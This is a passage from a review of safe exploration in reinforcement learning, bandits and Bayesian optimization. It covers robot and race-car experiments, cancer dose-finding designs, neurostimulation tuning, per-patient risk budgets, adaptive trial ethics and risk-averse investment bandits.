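Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. They trained each fallback policy under altered physics, for example with a different pendulum length, and then let SOOPER learn in the true environment. In five runs per task, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training, and its rewards matched or exceeded those of every other method that also stayed within the limit. It remained safe when the researchers added a random shift of up to 0.25 to every action, on a scale from −1 to 1, although the theorem doesn't cover this kind of disturbance.

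These results concern average costs. Wendl and colleagues estimated them from batches of 128 simulated runs, so a policy could pass even if some runs went over the limit.

The physical test used a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of touching a tyre was the car's kinetic energy on contact, so a gentle touch used up little of the limit. The fallback policy came from a simulator based on the physics of the car. In five repetitions, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning, and the trained car earned roughly twice the fallback policy's reward. SOOPER also improved without breaking the limit when the fallback policy came instead from 25,000 recorded steps, roughly ten minutes of driving.

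A good fallback policy also speeds up learning. In a simulated navigation task, SOOPER failed to learn within 200 episodes when it used the fallback policy only for safety and trained its own policy from scratch. It succeeded when its own policy started as a copy of the fallback. In other tests, the fallback policy took over less often as training went on.

The race car experiment is good evidence that the method works on a real machine with delays and noise. But a small car can be reset after it hits a tyre, and SOOPER relies on such resets. Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work.

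### How much violation remains when the limit is zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set the limit to zero because they consider no catastrophic failure acceptable. Their work shows how hard it is for a neural-network policy to avoid violations even after many accidents in training. It does not test safe exploration, because it considers only the safety of the trained policy and assumes that training takes place in a simulator.

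With a limit of zero, CPO spends much of its time on recovery steps and so learns little about the task. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest cost reduction available, 75% in the experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. For problems with finitely many states, Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to zero cost if that is possible, and to the highest reward among zero-cost policies. The table shows averages over five runs of 20 million training steps each:

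| Task | SB-TRPO: episodes without violation | SB-TRPO: average cost | SB-TRPO: reward | CPO: episodes without violation | CPO: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 0.0003 | 860 | 100% | 880 |
| Car Circle | 99% | 0.28 | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98% | 0.87 | 49 | 99% | −3.8 |
| Point Push | 79% | 8 | 0.43 | 77% | −1.6 |
| Car Push | 71% | 14 | 0.53 | 93% | −1.4 |
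| Point Goal | 68% | 18 | 2.4 | 86% | −1.5 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 18 | 2.1 | 82% | −0.89 |

On Car Goal, about one episode in three contained a violation, and the average cost of those episodes was about 53. The policy's average cost over all episodes was 18, so it would still count as safe under the usual limit of 25. None of the ten methods Wagner and colleagues used for comparison did better than 89% on this task, and the one that reached 89% earned a negative reward. They attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy estimates from limited data, and they recommend adding separate safeguards when the system is in use.

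### Zero violation on average

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves that learning with zero violation is possible, in the sense that, with high probability, every policy the learner runs keeps costs below fixed limits. The learner also balances several rewards, such as curing patients and keeping treatment short. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and it requires the learner to know a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and to know that cost.

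In each episode, the learner computes an optimistic policy and the highest plausible value C of its expected cost. If C is above the limit τ, the learner makes a random draw and runs the known safe policy, with expected cost C₀, with probability

ψ = (C − τ) / (C − C₀).

Otherwise it runs the new policy for the whole episode. Averaged over the draw, the expected cost is then at most τ.

Suppose the clinic permits serious bleeding in one patient in 100, and the standard treatment causes it in one in 200. An untried treatment might cause it in everyone, so C is 1 and ψ is about 0.995. The clinic may therefore give the untried treatment to about one patient in 200. A patient who gets it might be certain to bleed. This still counts as zero violation, but only because the random draw is part of the policy, as it is with the per-episode baseline limit.

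The guarantee weakens when the learner knows less. If it knows the safe policy but not its cost, it first has to measure the cost by running that policy. For the clinic, with ten million patients and δ = 0.05, the theorem allows up to about 6.6 million patients for this step, because the margin between the standard treatment and the limit is small. If the learner knows no safe policy, it has to search for one, and Li and colleagues can then show only that the total violation stays below a constant.

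### A guarantee with human feedback

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a guarantee that covers policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. In their setting, the system receives people's judgements of its answers instead of numerical rewards. It should become more helpful while its expected harmlessness stays above a threshold. The distance above the threshold is its margin. With one threshold, the method maximises

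helpfulness + η · log(margin),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero, which pushes the policy away from the threshold. The method also uses a low estimate of the margin and keeps each update small enough to use up at most half of it. To find out which change would help, the method has to try slightly altered policies, and the guarantee covers these too.

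The learner must start with a policy that is known to have some safety margin. The guarantee also requires knowing how sharply the policy's behaviour can change with its parameters, and how the quality of an answer affects people's judgements. Whenever some margins are small, a single change to the parameters must be able to improve all of them. Under these conditions, every policy stays safe with high probability. Safe again means safe on average, so individual answers can still be harmful.

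In a small artificial problem with six states, the new method used no unsafe policy in ten runs of 2,000 updates. A Lagrangian-type method broke a limit in 66.6% of its updates when feedback was fairly precise, and in 68.9% when it was noisy. The result was similar with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters. The estimated margin was negative for 43.5% of the Lagrangian-type method's policies and for none of the new method's. The new method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the Lagrangian-type method reached 2.94.

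The language-model test trained only eight parameters, with the rest of the model frozen. But with 300 updates and 256 judges per question, a full run still takes about 157 million judgements. The judges were simulated, and a company could hardly collect that many judgements from people.

### When the uncertainty estimates are wrong

SOOPER's proof assumes a well-calibrated model, but its experiments used neural networks. How far the proof applies to the experiments depends on whether the networks' uncertainty estimates are large enough, and evidence from a related system suggests that they may not be.

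Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a model that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. Five networks make the predictions, and the system treats their disagreement as uncertainty. The disagreement was a good guide to where the errors were largest, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for predictions 100 steps ahead (1 would be a perfect ranking). But the disagreement was far too small. Only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation, compared with the 68% or so expected if the uncertainty had been right.

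Part of the problem was that the released software starts all five networks from the same averaged prediction at each step, so their disagreement doesn't build up over time as their errors do. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. The networks also share many of their internal layers, which limits how much they can disagree. For the released model, Singh could correct the share within one standard deviation by rescaling the uncertainty, but not the share within two. Large errors, which are the most likely to cause an accident, therefore remained more common than the estimates implied.

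Ranking actions correctly by uncertainty is enough to decide where to explore, but a safety check also requires an accurate estimate of how large the uncertainty is. Suppose a robot must stay below 2 metres per second, and its model predicts a speed of 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A check that adds two standard deviations gets 1.9 and approves the action. If the typical error is actually 0.4, the robot could easily reach 2.1.

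Singh's results don't show that SOOPER is unsafe. Singh tested a different ensemble from SOOPER's, on one set of recordings of one robot using one gait, and trained no policy, so the results can't show how many accidents the errors would cause. But the test was probably easier than exploration, because the robot was moving in a familiar way. An exploring learner enters situations where it has little data, and networks trained on the same data may agree there and all be wrong. Planning can make this worse, because a search for high reward tends to favour actions whose dangers the model fails to predict.

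Requiring agreement among several models doesn't remove this problem. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require a policy to be safe in every model in a finite sampled set. They prove safety with high probability under regularity conditions, and their method also explored safely on real robots. But with neural networks, the sampled models could all miss the same danger. As with SafeOpt's constants, the data that would reveal the error are in regions the learner isn't yet allowed to explore.

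Another option is to limit exploration based on actual violations. The planner in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) may explore beyond what its risk model predicts is safe. After one violation, it can't explore in the same scenario again for about 20 missions. The violation rate during training therefore stays near 5%, no matter how slowly the risk model learns. This works even if the network's estimates are poor, but only where one violation in 20 missions is acceptable.

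## What does safe exploration look like in medicine?

Cancer researchers were exploring under safety limits before machine learning researchers took up the problem. A phase I trial gives a new drug to people, often for the first time, to find the maximum tolerated dose. This is the highest dose at which the risk of an unacceptable side effect (a dose-limiting toxicity) stays within a target. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* puts the usual target at around 20–33%, far more permissive than the clinic's limit of one bleed in a hundred patients. People in these trials have often run out of other treatments, and too low a dose can also be a risk, because it may not work. According to *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials*, most responses occur at 80% to 120% of the maximum tolerated dose.

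### The 3+3 design

The 3+3 design, the most common rule for raising doses in cancer trials, needs no statistical model. In its usual form, three patients get the lowest dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three get the next dose up. If one has a toxicity, three more patients get the same dose, and the dose goes up only if none of those three has one. If two patients at the same dose have toxicities, the trial ends and the dose below becomes the recommended one. Like SafeOpt, the design takes small steps outward from an action presumed safe, but it tests each dose on at most six patients.

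With so few patients, luck matters a great deal. If a dose harms a share p of patients, the trial moves past it with probability

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² · (1 − p)³.

Under the 3+3 rule, a trial has a 17% chance of moving to a higher dose after testing one that harms half of all patients, and a 49% chance after testing one that harms 30%. It also has a 9% chance of stopping at a dose that harms only 10%. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* adds that the rule is the same whatever the true toxicity rate, and that it never lets a trial return to a higher dose after lowering it.

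Better designs have been slow to replace the 3+3 design. Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues (2012), in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*, looked at 84 first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs from the preceding decade. Of these, 49% used the 3+3 design and 7% used a modified version of the main model-based method. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, suggest that simple rules may survive only because they are easy to explain.

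### One dosing decision, worked through

The main model-based method, the continual reassessment method or CRM, dates from 1990. It fits one curve to all the results, so each patient's outcome gives information about every dose. A common form is

pₖ = sₖᵃ,

where pₖ is the toxicity rate of dose k and sₖ is the doctors' advance guess of that rate. The unknown number a shifts the whole curve. Above 1, the drug is milder than the doctors guessed, and below 1 it is harsher. After each group of patients, the CRM updates its beliefs about a and picks the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target, whether above or below.

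Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) guards more strongly against overdosing than underdosing. It picks the highest dose whose probability of being too toxic is no more than a set cap, such as 25%.

Suppose a trial has four doses and a target of 30%. To keep the arithmetic short, the doctors consider only three values of a (2, 1 and ½) and think them equally likely:

| Toxicity rate | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
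|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild drug | 1% | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| Medium drug | 9% | 16% | 25% | 36% |
| Harsh drug | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

Three patients have taken dose 1 and three have taken dose 2, all without a toxicity. Of three patients on dose 3, one had a toxicity. The likelihood of these results is 0.91³ · 0.84³ · 0.25 · 0.75², or about 0.063, for the medium drug, about 0.050 for the mild drug and about 0.009 for the harsh one. Dividing each likelihood by the sum of all three gives probabilities of 51.6% for the medium drug, 40.8% for the mild one and 7.6% for the harsh one.

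The expected toxicity, averaged over the three curves, is 19% at dose 3 and 28% at dose 4. The CRM therefore gives the next patients dose 4, right after a toxicity. But there is a 59% probability that the drug is medium or harsh, in which case dose 4 is too toxic. EWOC stays at dose 3, which is too toxic only if the drug is harsh. The 3+3 design also stays at dose 3, as it always does after one toxicity in three patients.

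If the next three patients on dose 3 have no toxicity, the 3+3 design moves up to dose 4. EWOC stays at dose 3, because the probability that dose 4 is too toxic has fallen only to 40%. It would move up after ten patients had taken dose 3 with just the one toxicity. Under EWOC, four more patients would therefore get dose 3 instead of dose 4, which might work better for them.

Newer designs add further safeguards. *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (2025) includes a "coherence" rule, which in such designs prevents a dose increase right after a toxicity, and a rule that ends the trial if no dose looks safe enough. Under its formula, one toxicity in three patients means a 50% probability that the dose's toxicity rate exceeds a 30% target, and two in three means 91%. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2024), in *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided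 by Ordinal Toxicity Grades*, slow the escalation when a patient has a moderate side effect, so researchers can learn from warning signs before serious harm occurs.

Regulators have not always accepted such methods. In June 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected a proposal to use EWOC and imposed a variation of the older up-and-down rule, according to *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues, 2015). In their simulations, the imposed design performed worse than three versions of EWOC. Rogatko and his coauthor Tighiouart have long worked on EWOC, so they are not neutral judges of it.

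### Bandits with a toxicity limit

Dose-finding designs traditionally learn only from toxicity. In *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020) present SEEDA, an algorithm that also learns whether the drug works. It estimates the toxicity curve with the same one-parameter model as the CRM, keeps a set of admissible doses, and applies UCB1 to the cure rates within that set.

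Shen and colleagues' formula keeps a dose admissible as long as it could still be safe, as in the doubly optimistic methods described earlier, although they describe the admissible doses as ones that meet the toxicity limit with high confidence. The formula adds a margin to the estimate of a, and a higher a means a milder drug, so the margin makes doses look safer. Their theorems fit this reading, since SEEDA rarely excludes a safe dose and excludes the unsafe ones only after enough patients. The expected number of patients on unsafe doses stays below a constant, however long the trial runs.

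The simulations used six doses and a toxicity limit of 35%. In the first scenario below, the toxicity rates were 1%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 45% and 60%. In the second they were 10%, 20%, 25%, 40%, 50% and 60%. SEEDA-Plateau is a variant for drugs whose benefit rises with the dose and then levels off. The table adds up the shares of patients who got doses above the limit:

| Design | First scenario | Second scenario |
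|---|---|---|
| SEEDA-Plateau | 16% | 14% |
| SEEDA | 17% | 27% |
| 3+3 | 23% | 19% |
| CRM with a 25% overdose cap | 36% | 67% |
| UCB1, ignoring toxicity | 45% | 68% |
| CRM | 63% | 100% |

In the first scenario, the CRM worked as designed, because the dose with 45% toxicity was the closest to the 35% limit. In the second, it gave 99% of patients the dose with 50% toxicity, although the dose with 40% was closer to the limit. With so many simulated patients, a properly working CRM should have found the closer dose, so the comparison probably makes the method look worse than it is. The old 3+3 design also gave fewer overdoses than SEEDA in the second scenario.

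SEEDA's formal goal is to keep average toxicity across the trial below the limit, which is a weak requirement. In the first scenario, UCB1 gave 45% of patients an overdose, yet the average toxicity across all its patients works out to 32%, within the limit, because mild doses offset the harsh ones.

SEEDA also begins by trying each dose on a different patient. In the first scenario, the sixth patient would get a dose that harms 60% of those who take it. No first-in-human trial could start like that. The simulated trials were also much larger than real ones. A 3+3 trial of six doses needs at most 36 patients. The paper describes 300 groups of three, though its supplement gives a size of 100 for the first comparison.

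Later designs are more cautious. *SDF-Bayes* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2021) chooses the drug combination most likely to be the maximum tolerated one, but only among combinations with a high probability of being safe. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Kanrar, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one Thompson sampler for benefit and another for safety, and takes each patient's characteristics into account. Its results on data from a recent phase IIb study agreed with the study's actual findings. *Bayesian Optimization for Dose Finding with Two Agents* (2026) simulates trials of at most 40 patients. If no permitted combination of the two drugs passes the safety test, the design uses a fallback, and if this happens three times in a row, the trial stops.

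### Learning on one person

Safe Bayesian optimization suits electrical stimulation therapy because a doctor can try many stimulator settings on the same patient. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) applied StageOpt, a relative of SafeOpt, to a tetraplegic patient with a stimulator on the spinal cord. StageOpt first expands the set of settings it classifies as safe, then searches for the best one within that set.

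The patient did 564 gripping trials over ten weeks with a 32-electrode stimulator. Bad stimulation patterns can be painful and can set back rehabilitation, so every pattern tried had to stay above a safety threshold. StageOpt tried no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns worked better than the physicians' best choice.

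This is one of the few tests of safe exploration on a person, and the result is good. But the test involved one patient and had no comparison group. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm assumes the patient's response does not change over time, yet ten weeks of practice may improve a person's grip under any stimulation. If the trials were independent, 564 without an unsafe pattern would still be compatible with a true rate of about one unsafe pattern in 190 trials.

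With many more settings to adjust, strict safety can stop learning. Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, found that SafeOpt could not expand its safe set in a problem with 1,000 adjustable numbers. Their method requires only that each trial be safe with a chosen probability. It can judge safety by the upper confidence bound if that probability is below one half, but has to use the lower bound again if the probability is higher. They also used the method to control human movement through neural stimulation.

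Deep-brain stimulation treats tremor and some psychiatric illnesses, but it currently requires months of trial and error by a clinician, according to *SAFE-OPT* (2024). That paper adds safety constraints to Bayesian optimization because the unconstrained version could trigger dangerous side effects. *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* describes a system for people with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor that measures the tremor with a smartwatch and adjusts the stimulator's settings automatically.

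A search for the best stimulation settings may drift towards dangerous ones. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* found in simulations that standard methods test extreme settings too often, because uncertainty is greatest there. This preference for the unknown makes optimism risky. In neuromodulation, slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure. The problem was worst when the treatment effect was small, as it usually is in neurology and psychiatry.

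Other recent experiments have focused more on whether the optimization works than on whether it is safe. In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, the algorithm adjusted the current to minimize the reaction times of six rats. It settled on a helpful setting for all six, similar to the one found by an exhaustive search. Cohen Kadosh, Ciobotaru and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized home based neurostimulation via AI optimization augments sustained attention*, adjusted stimulation remotely for people at home and compared it with a sham treatment, without telling participants which one they received. The spinal-cord experiment had no such comparison.

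### A budget for every patient

The baseline constraint in earlier sections lets a learner save up credit on some patients and spend it on another. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, forbid this. They give every episode, which in medicine means every patient, its own exploration budget η. With high probability, the learner must satisfy

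Σₜ max{V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ), 0} ≤ η.

V(sₜ) is the outcome the patient can expect from following the baseline policy from now on, and Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the outcome the patient can expect from taking action aₜ and then following the baseline. The sum is therefore the total expected harm from all exploratory steps. A good decision later in the treatment cannot cancel an earlier bad one, because the maximum with zero keeps every term from being negative.

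The learner recomputes the baseline after each patient from all the data so far, using pessimistic estimates. If the data show that a treatment works well, the next patient is entitled to that treatment or one only slightly worse.

The learner follows an optimistic policy called UCBVI and keeps a running, pessimistic estimate of the harm so far. Once the estimate exceeds η/2, the learner switches to the baseline policy for the rest of the episode. Suppose the clinic's patients make ten weekly visits and η is half a good week, so the limit is 0.25 good weeks. A patient given an experimental drug at the second visit might lose 0.2 good weeks, which is under the limit, so the learner can experiment again. If the patient might lose another 0.15 from a second experiment, the estimate rises to 0.35, and the patient gets the baseline treatment at all later visits.

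On its own, this rule would use up the budget in the first few visits, and the clinic would learn nothing about later ones. The learner therefore records the patient's condition when the override happens. It treats the next patients with the baseline until one reaches the same condition, then resumes exploring with that patient. The pieces from several patients together form one complete run of the optimistic policy, which Xu and colleagues call a meta-episode.

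The learner provably stays within the budget, and its regret still grows only with the square root of the number of patients. The proof relies on two strong assumptions. No single action may cause harm greater than η/2, which rules out a drug that can kill. Under any policy, the average time for a patient to get from any condition to any other must be at most half an episode.

Their own sepsis simulation cannot meet the second assumption, because it has 750 health states and episodes of only 20 steps. If the average time to reach every state were at most ten steps, each state would have at least an even chance of being reached within 20. Patients would then pass through at least 375 states on average, but an episode allows at most 20. The simulation therefore tests the algorithm under conditions that its theorem does not cover.

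The learner treated simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, by choosing among 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The simulator came from an earlier model built on intensive-care records. The learner started with 500 past episodes and then treated 50,000 simulated patients, with budgets from 0.078 to 0.119. It stayed within the budget most of the time. UCBVI and an algorithm with the older, averaged constraint exceeded it significantly more often, while the regret of all three levelled off at similar rates.

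The second simulation covered HIV treatment, with two drugs that the learner could switch on or off every five days for 1,000 days. Neural networks replaced the exact calculations, so no guarantee applied. After 1,000 simulated patients, the highest returns, in millions of reward points, were:

| Method | Highest return |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, budget 40 | 3.84 ± 0.04 |
| Xu and colleagues, budget 60 | 3.72 ± 0.09 |
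| Xu and colleagues, budget 100 | 3.78 ± 0.03 |
| Pessimistic learner that never explores | 3.75 ± 0.09 |
| ε-greedy learner | 3.82 ± 0.04 |

The new method broke the constraint much less often than ordinary Q-learning, with almost no loss of reward. The evidence that exploration helped is weaker. The smallest budget gave the best result, and most of the differences are within the margins of error. The returns are also the best each method reached, so they don't measure how well its patients did on average.

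Both experiments used simulated patients, who may respond differently from real ones. The sepsis simulator sorts each patient into one of 750 types and assumes that the records show what each treatment causes. But doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a drug can look harmful just because sicker patients received it. The simulator also has little basis for predicting the effects of doses that doctors rarely used, which are the doses an exploring learner would tend to try.

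Simulation can still replace some of the early tests. Insulin dosing is a good example, because a sensor can measure glucose every few minutes and doctors agree on what counts as dangerously low. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of insulin-dosing algorithms, but not for trials in people.

### Who bears the risk and who gains

The tetraplegic patient who took the risk of the 564 trials also got the benefit, since the algorithm was looking for the setting that suited him or her best. A bad trial early on could help the algorithm find a better setting for the same patient later. The patient could also feel at once whether a setting hurt.

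In a dose-finding trial, the risk and the benefit fall on different people. The last group in a 3+3 trial gets a dose that proves too toxic, and later patients benefit because doctors know which dose is too high. The first group may get too little of the drug to help. In the first SEEDA scenario, the 3+3 design gave 34% of patients one of the two lowest doses, which worked for 10% and 35% of people, compared with 60% for the best doses. Shen and colleagues note that people with advanced cancer usually join such trials hoping for treatment, so a design that protects them from side effects may still leave them without effective treatment.

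A budget for each patient limits how much one person can lose for the benefit of others. But someone who gets a slightly worse treatment so that the clinic can learn has still lost something, and only that person can agree to it. Trial participants sign a consent form. A hospital whose software kept exploring during routine care would need some equivalent, because its patients would have no reason to suspect that they were part of an experiment.

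### Adaptive allocation and its critics

Bandit methods are meant to improve outcomes for trial participants by assigning more of them to whichever treatment has worked better so far. Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients and another 40%. A trial that splits 200 patients evenly cures 100 of them on average, while one that gives 180 the better treatment cures 116.

Splitting the patients 180 to 20 weakens the evidence, because the precision of a comparison depends mostly on the smaller group. The trial measures the difference only about as precisely as one with 72 patients split evenly. The participants get the 16 extra cures, while everyone treated afterwards bears the added risk of a wrong conclusion. This can be worthwhile for a rare disease, where the participants may be a large share of all the patients there will ever be, but it usually isn't for a common one.

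Trial statisticians also worry about changes over time. Suppose two treatments are equally good, but better nursing raises the cure rate from 40% to 60% halfway through the trial. The first 100 patients are split evenly. Treatment A happens to be ahead, so it goes to 80 of the next 100. Overall, A cures 68 of 130 patients (52%) and B cures 32 of 70 (46%), a difference that comes entirely from the timing. Analysts can correct for this by comparing patients within each period, but a bandit that changes its allocation after every patient leaves few patients to compare in each one.

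In 1985, Bartlett and colleagues tested a heart-lung machine on newborns whose lungs were failing, using a rule that favoured whichever treatment had succeeded. Eleven babies got the machine and lived, and the one who got standard care died. Statisticians argued for years about what could be concluded from a single control patient. Shen and colleagues list lack of randomization, reduced statistical power and problems of estimation among the weaknesses of earlier bandit designs.

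These objections matter most in late trials, which are meant to establish that a drug works, and less in phase I, where there is often no comparison group and every serious design adapts the dose anyway.

Regulators draw a similar line in a draft guideline for confirmatory trials, which allows "pre-specified modifications" based on an interim analysis, according to EMA's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug rules across regions, endorsed the draft in June 2025. According to the draft, ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), known as E20, adaptive designs could speed up drug development without lowering scientific standards. The FDA issued it for comment that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), which is non-binding and not for implementation.

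A bandit algorithm could meet that condition if the sponsor fixed the whole rule in advance, including the safety limit and the conditions for stopping. Meeting it would be harder for a neural network whose designers adjust its settings as results come in. The draft also expects sponsors to justify an adaptive design. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that drug companies and industry groups have objected that this takes more work than justifying a conventional design.

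In its 2019 guidance, the FDA asks sponsors to keep doctors and participants from learning of adaptive changes as far as possible, according to GMP News' *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*. Bandit algorithms make this difficult when people can tell the treatments apart. A doctor who sees nine of the last ten patients get the same treatment can guess which treatment is doing better, and may start choosing which patients to enrol.

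## How can a learner limit losses when the stakes are money?

An investment loss leaves less money for the next round, unlike a failed treatment, which does not affect the next patient. Investment returns therefore multiply instead of adding up, so a strategy with a high average return can leave nearly everyone who follows it poorer.

### How a good average can ruin most people

Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, describe a bet on a fair coin in which heads raises the gambler's wealth by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% per round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so wealth typically shrinks by about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.95). After 100 rounds with 50 heads, the gambler has 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the starting wealth left.

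The expected wealth after 100 rounds is still about 130 times the stake. More than 95% of that average comes from the luckiest 0.6% of gamblers, who get at least 63 heads. Only about 14% of all gamblers finish with more than they started with.

A learner that maximises average percentage return, as UCB1 would, chooses this bet over keeping the money. The simplest remedy is to use the logarithm of the growth factor as the reward, because logarithms add when factors multiply. The bet then averages −0.053 per round, so the learner keeps its cash. The average logarithm can also be used to choose how much to stake, which is the idea behind the Kelly criterion of the 1950s. A gambler who stakes a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by either 1.125 or 0.9, and is typically 86% richer after 100 rounds.

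The 2009 paper *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* gives the typical growth rate of a continuously fluctuating price as μ − σ²/2, where μ is the expected rate and σ the volatility. In its example, an expected gain of 5% with a volatility of 45% becomes a typical loss of 5.1%.

Peters and Adamou conclude that economists are wrong to model individuals as maximising expected utility. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, sides with the economists. The dispute hardly matters here, because Peters and Adamou themselves show that maximising the expected logarithm of wealth leads to the same choices.

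However, the logarithm reflects long-run growth, while an investor with debts due next month may care more about the next few weeks. The logarithm is also minus infinity at zero wealth, so confidence bounds that need a limited range of rewards fail if a bet can lose everything.

### Penalising variance

Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, put risk into the objective directly. They score each arm by its mean–variance,

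MVᵢ = σᵢ² − ρμᵢ,

where σᵢ² is the variance of the arm's rewards, μᵢ their average, and ρ the investor's tolerance for risk. The best arm has the lowest score. Their algorithm, MV-LCB, estimates the score from past rewards and picks the arm with the lowest value of

estimated MVᵢ − (5 + ρ) · √(ln(1/δ) / (2Tᵢ)).

MV-LCB penalizes an arm for variance, whereas UCB-V gives high-variance arms a bonus. But MV-LCB is still optimistic, because the second term gives a rarely tried arm a better score than its past results alone would.

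Regret in this setting compares the mean–variance of all the rewards the learner received with that of the best arm, so switching between arms can add to the regret even if every arm is steady. Suppose one arm always pays 0, another always pays 1, and the investor cares only about variance (ρ = 0). Both arms have zero variance, so MV-LCB keeps alternating between them. The resulting rewards have a variance of 0.25, and the regret stays at 0.25 however long the run. Sani and colleagues call this extra variance "exploration risk".

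The second algorithm, ExpExp, avoids the problem by testing all arms equally for a fixed period and then keeping the one that did best. Its expected regret is at most 2K/n^(1/3) for K arms and n rounds. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, it tests for about 160 rounds and the bound is about 0.19, which is weak because rewards between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

Low regret of this kind doesn't guarantee a good result in any single run. A learner that picks one of the two steady arms at random and keeps it has zero regret at ρ = 0 but a 50% chance of earning nothing.

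Variance also counts unexpected gains as risk. Suppose option A always pays 0.5 and option B pays 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. B never pays less than A, but with ρ = 0.2, B scores −0.0875 and A scores −0.1, so the investor, who minimizes this score, would choose A.

### Looking only at the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α avoids this by averaging the rewards in the worst fraction α of cases. If the five worst of 100 daily returns are −6%, −4%, −4%, −3% and −3%, the estimated CVaR at 5% is −4%.

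Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud (2014), in *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety*, use CVaR in an algorithm called MARAB. It picks the arm with the highest value of

estimated CVaRᵢ − C · √(ln⌈αt⌉ / ⌈αTᵢ⌉),

where C is a constant and the brackets mean rounding up. This is a lower confidence bound, so if two arms have equally good records, MARAB prefers the one it has used more. The disadvantage is that an arm with poor early results may never get another trial.

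Galichet and colleagues proved a regret bound only for the limiting case of MARAB that always picks the arm whose worst reward so far is highest. The bound measures ordinary regret in average reward and assumes that the arm with the best worst case also has the best average, so it doesn't cover problems where caution lowers average reward. In a test on managing a battery, with 20 strategies and 117 stored outcomes for each, MARAB had slightly more regret than well-tuned UCB and slightly better results among its worst rounds. MV-LCB did worse than every other algorithm on both measures.

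Regret for this objective can be measured by adding up, over all rounds, the gap between the best arm's CVaR and the chosen arm's. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (Baudry, Gautron and colleagues, 2020) gave the first algorithms whose regret by this measure grows as slowly as possible in the long run. For continuous rewards, the method randomly weights each arm's past rewards along with the highest reward that arm could give, computes the CVaR of the weighted rewards, and plays the arm with the highest CVaR. The proof requires bounded rewards. The paper's case study was a simulated maize farm.

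This measure concerns the risk of each separate choice, but an investor may care more about the chance that the whole run goes badly. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies this broader risk by applying CVaR to the learner's total regret.

### Why tail risk takes so much data

An average uses every observation, while CVaR at 5% depends mainly on the worst twentieth. By that count alone, equal precision takes 20 times as much data, or 80 years of trading days instead of four. Formal guarantees can require far more. *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* (2018) bounds the error after N observations by a quantity of order

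√(ln(N/δ) / (α²N)).

At α = 5%, this requires roughly 400 times as many observations as the same bound for an average, or 1,600 years of data.

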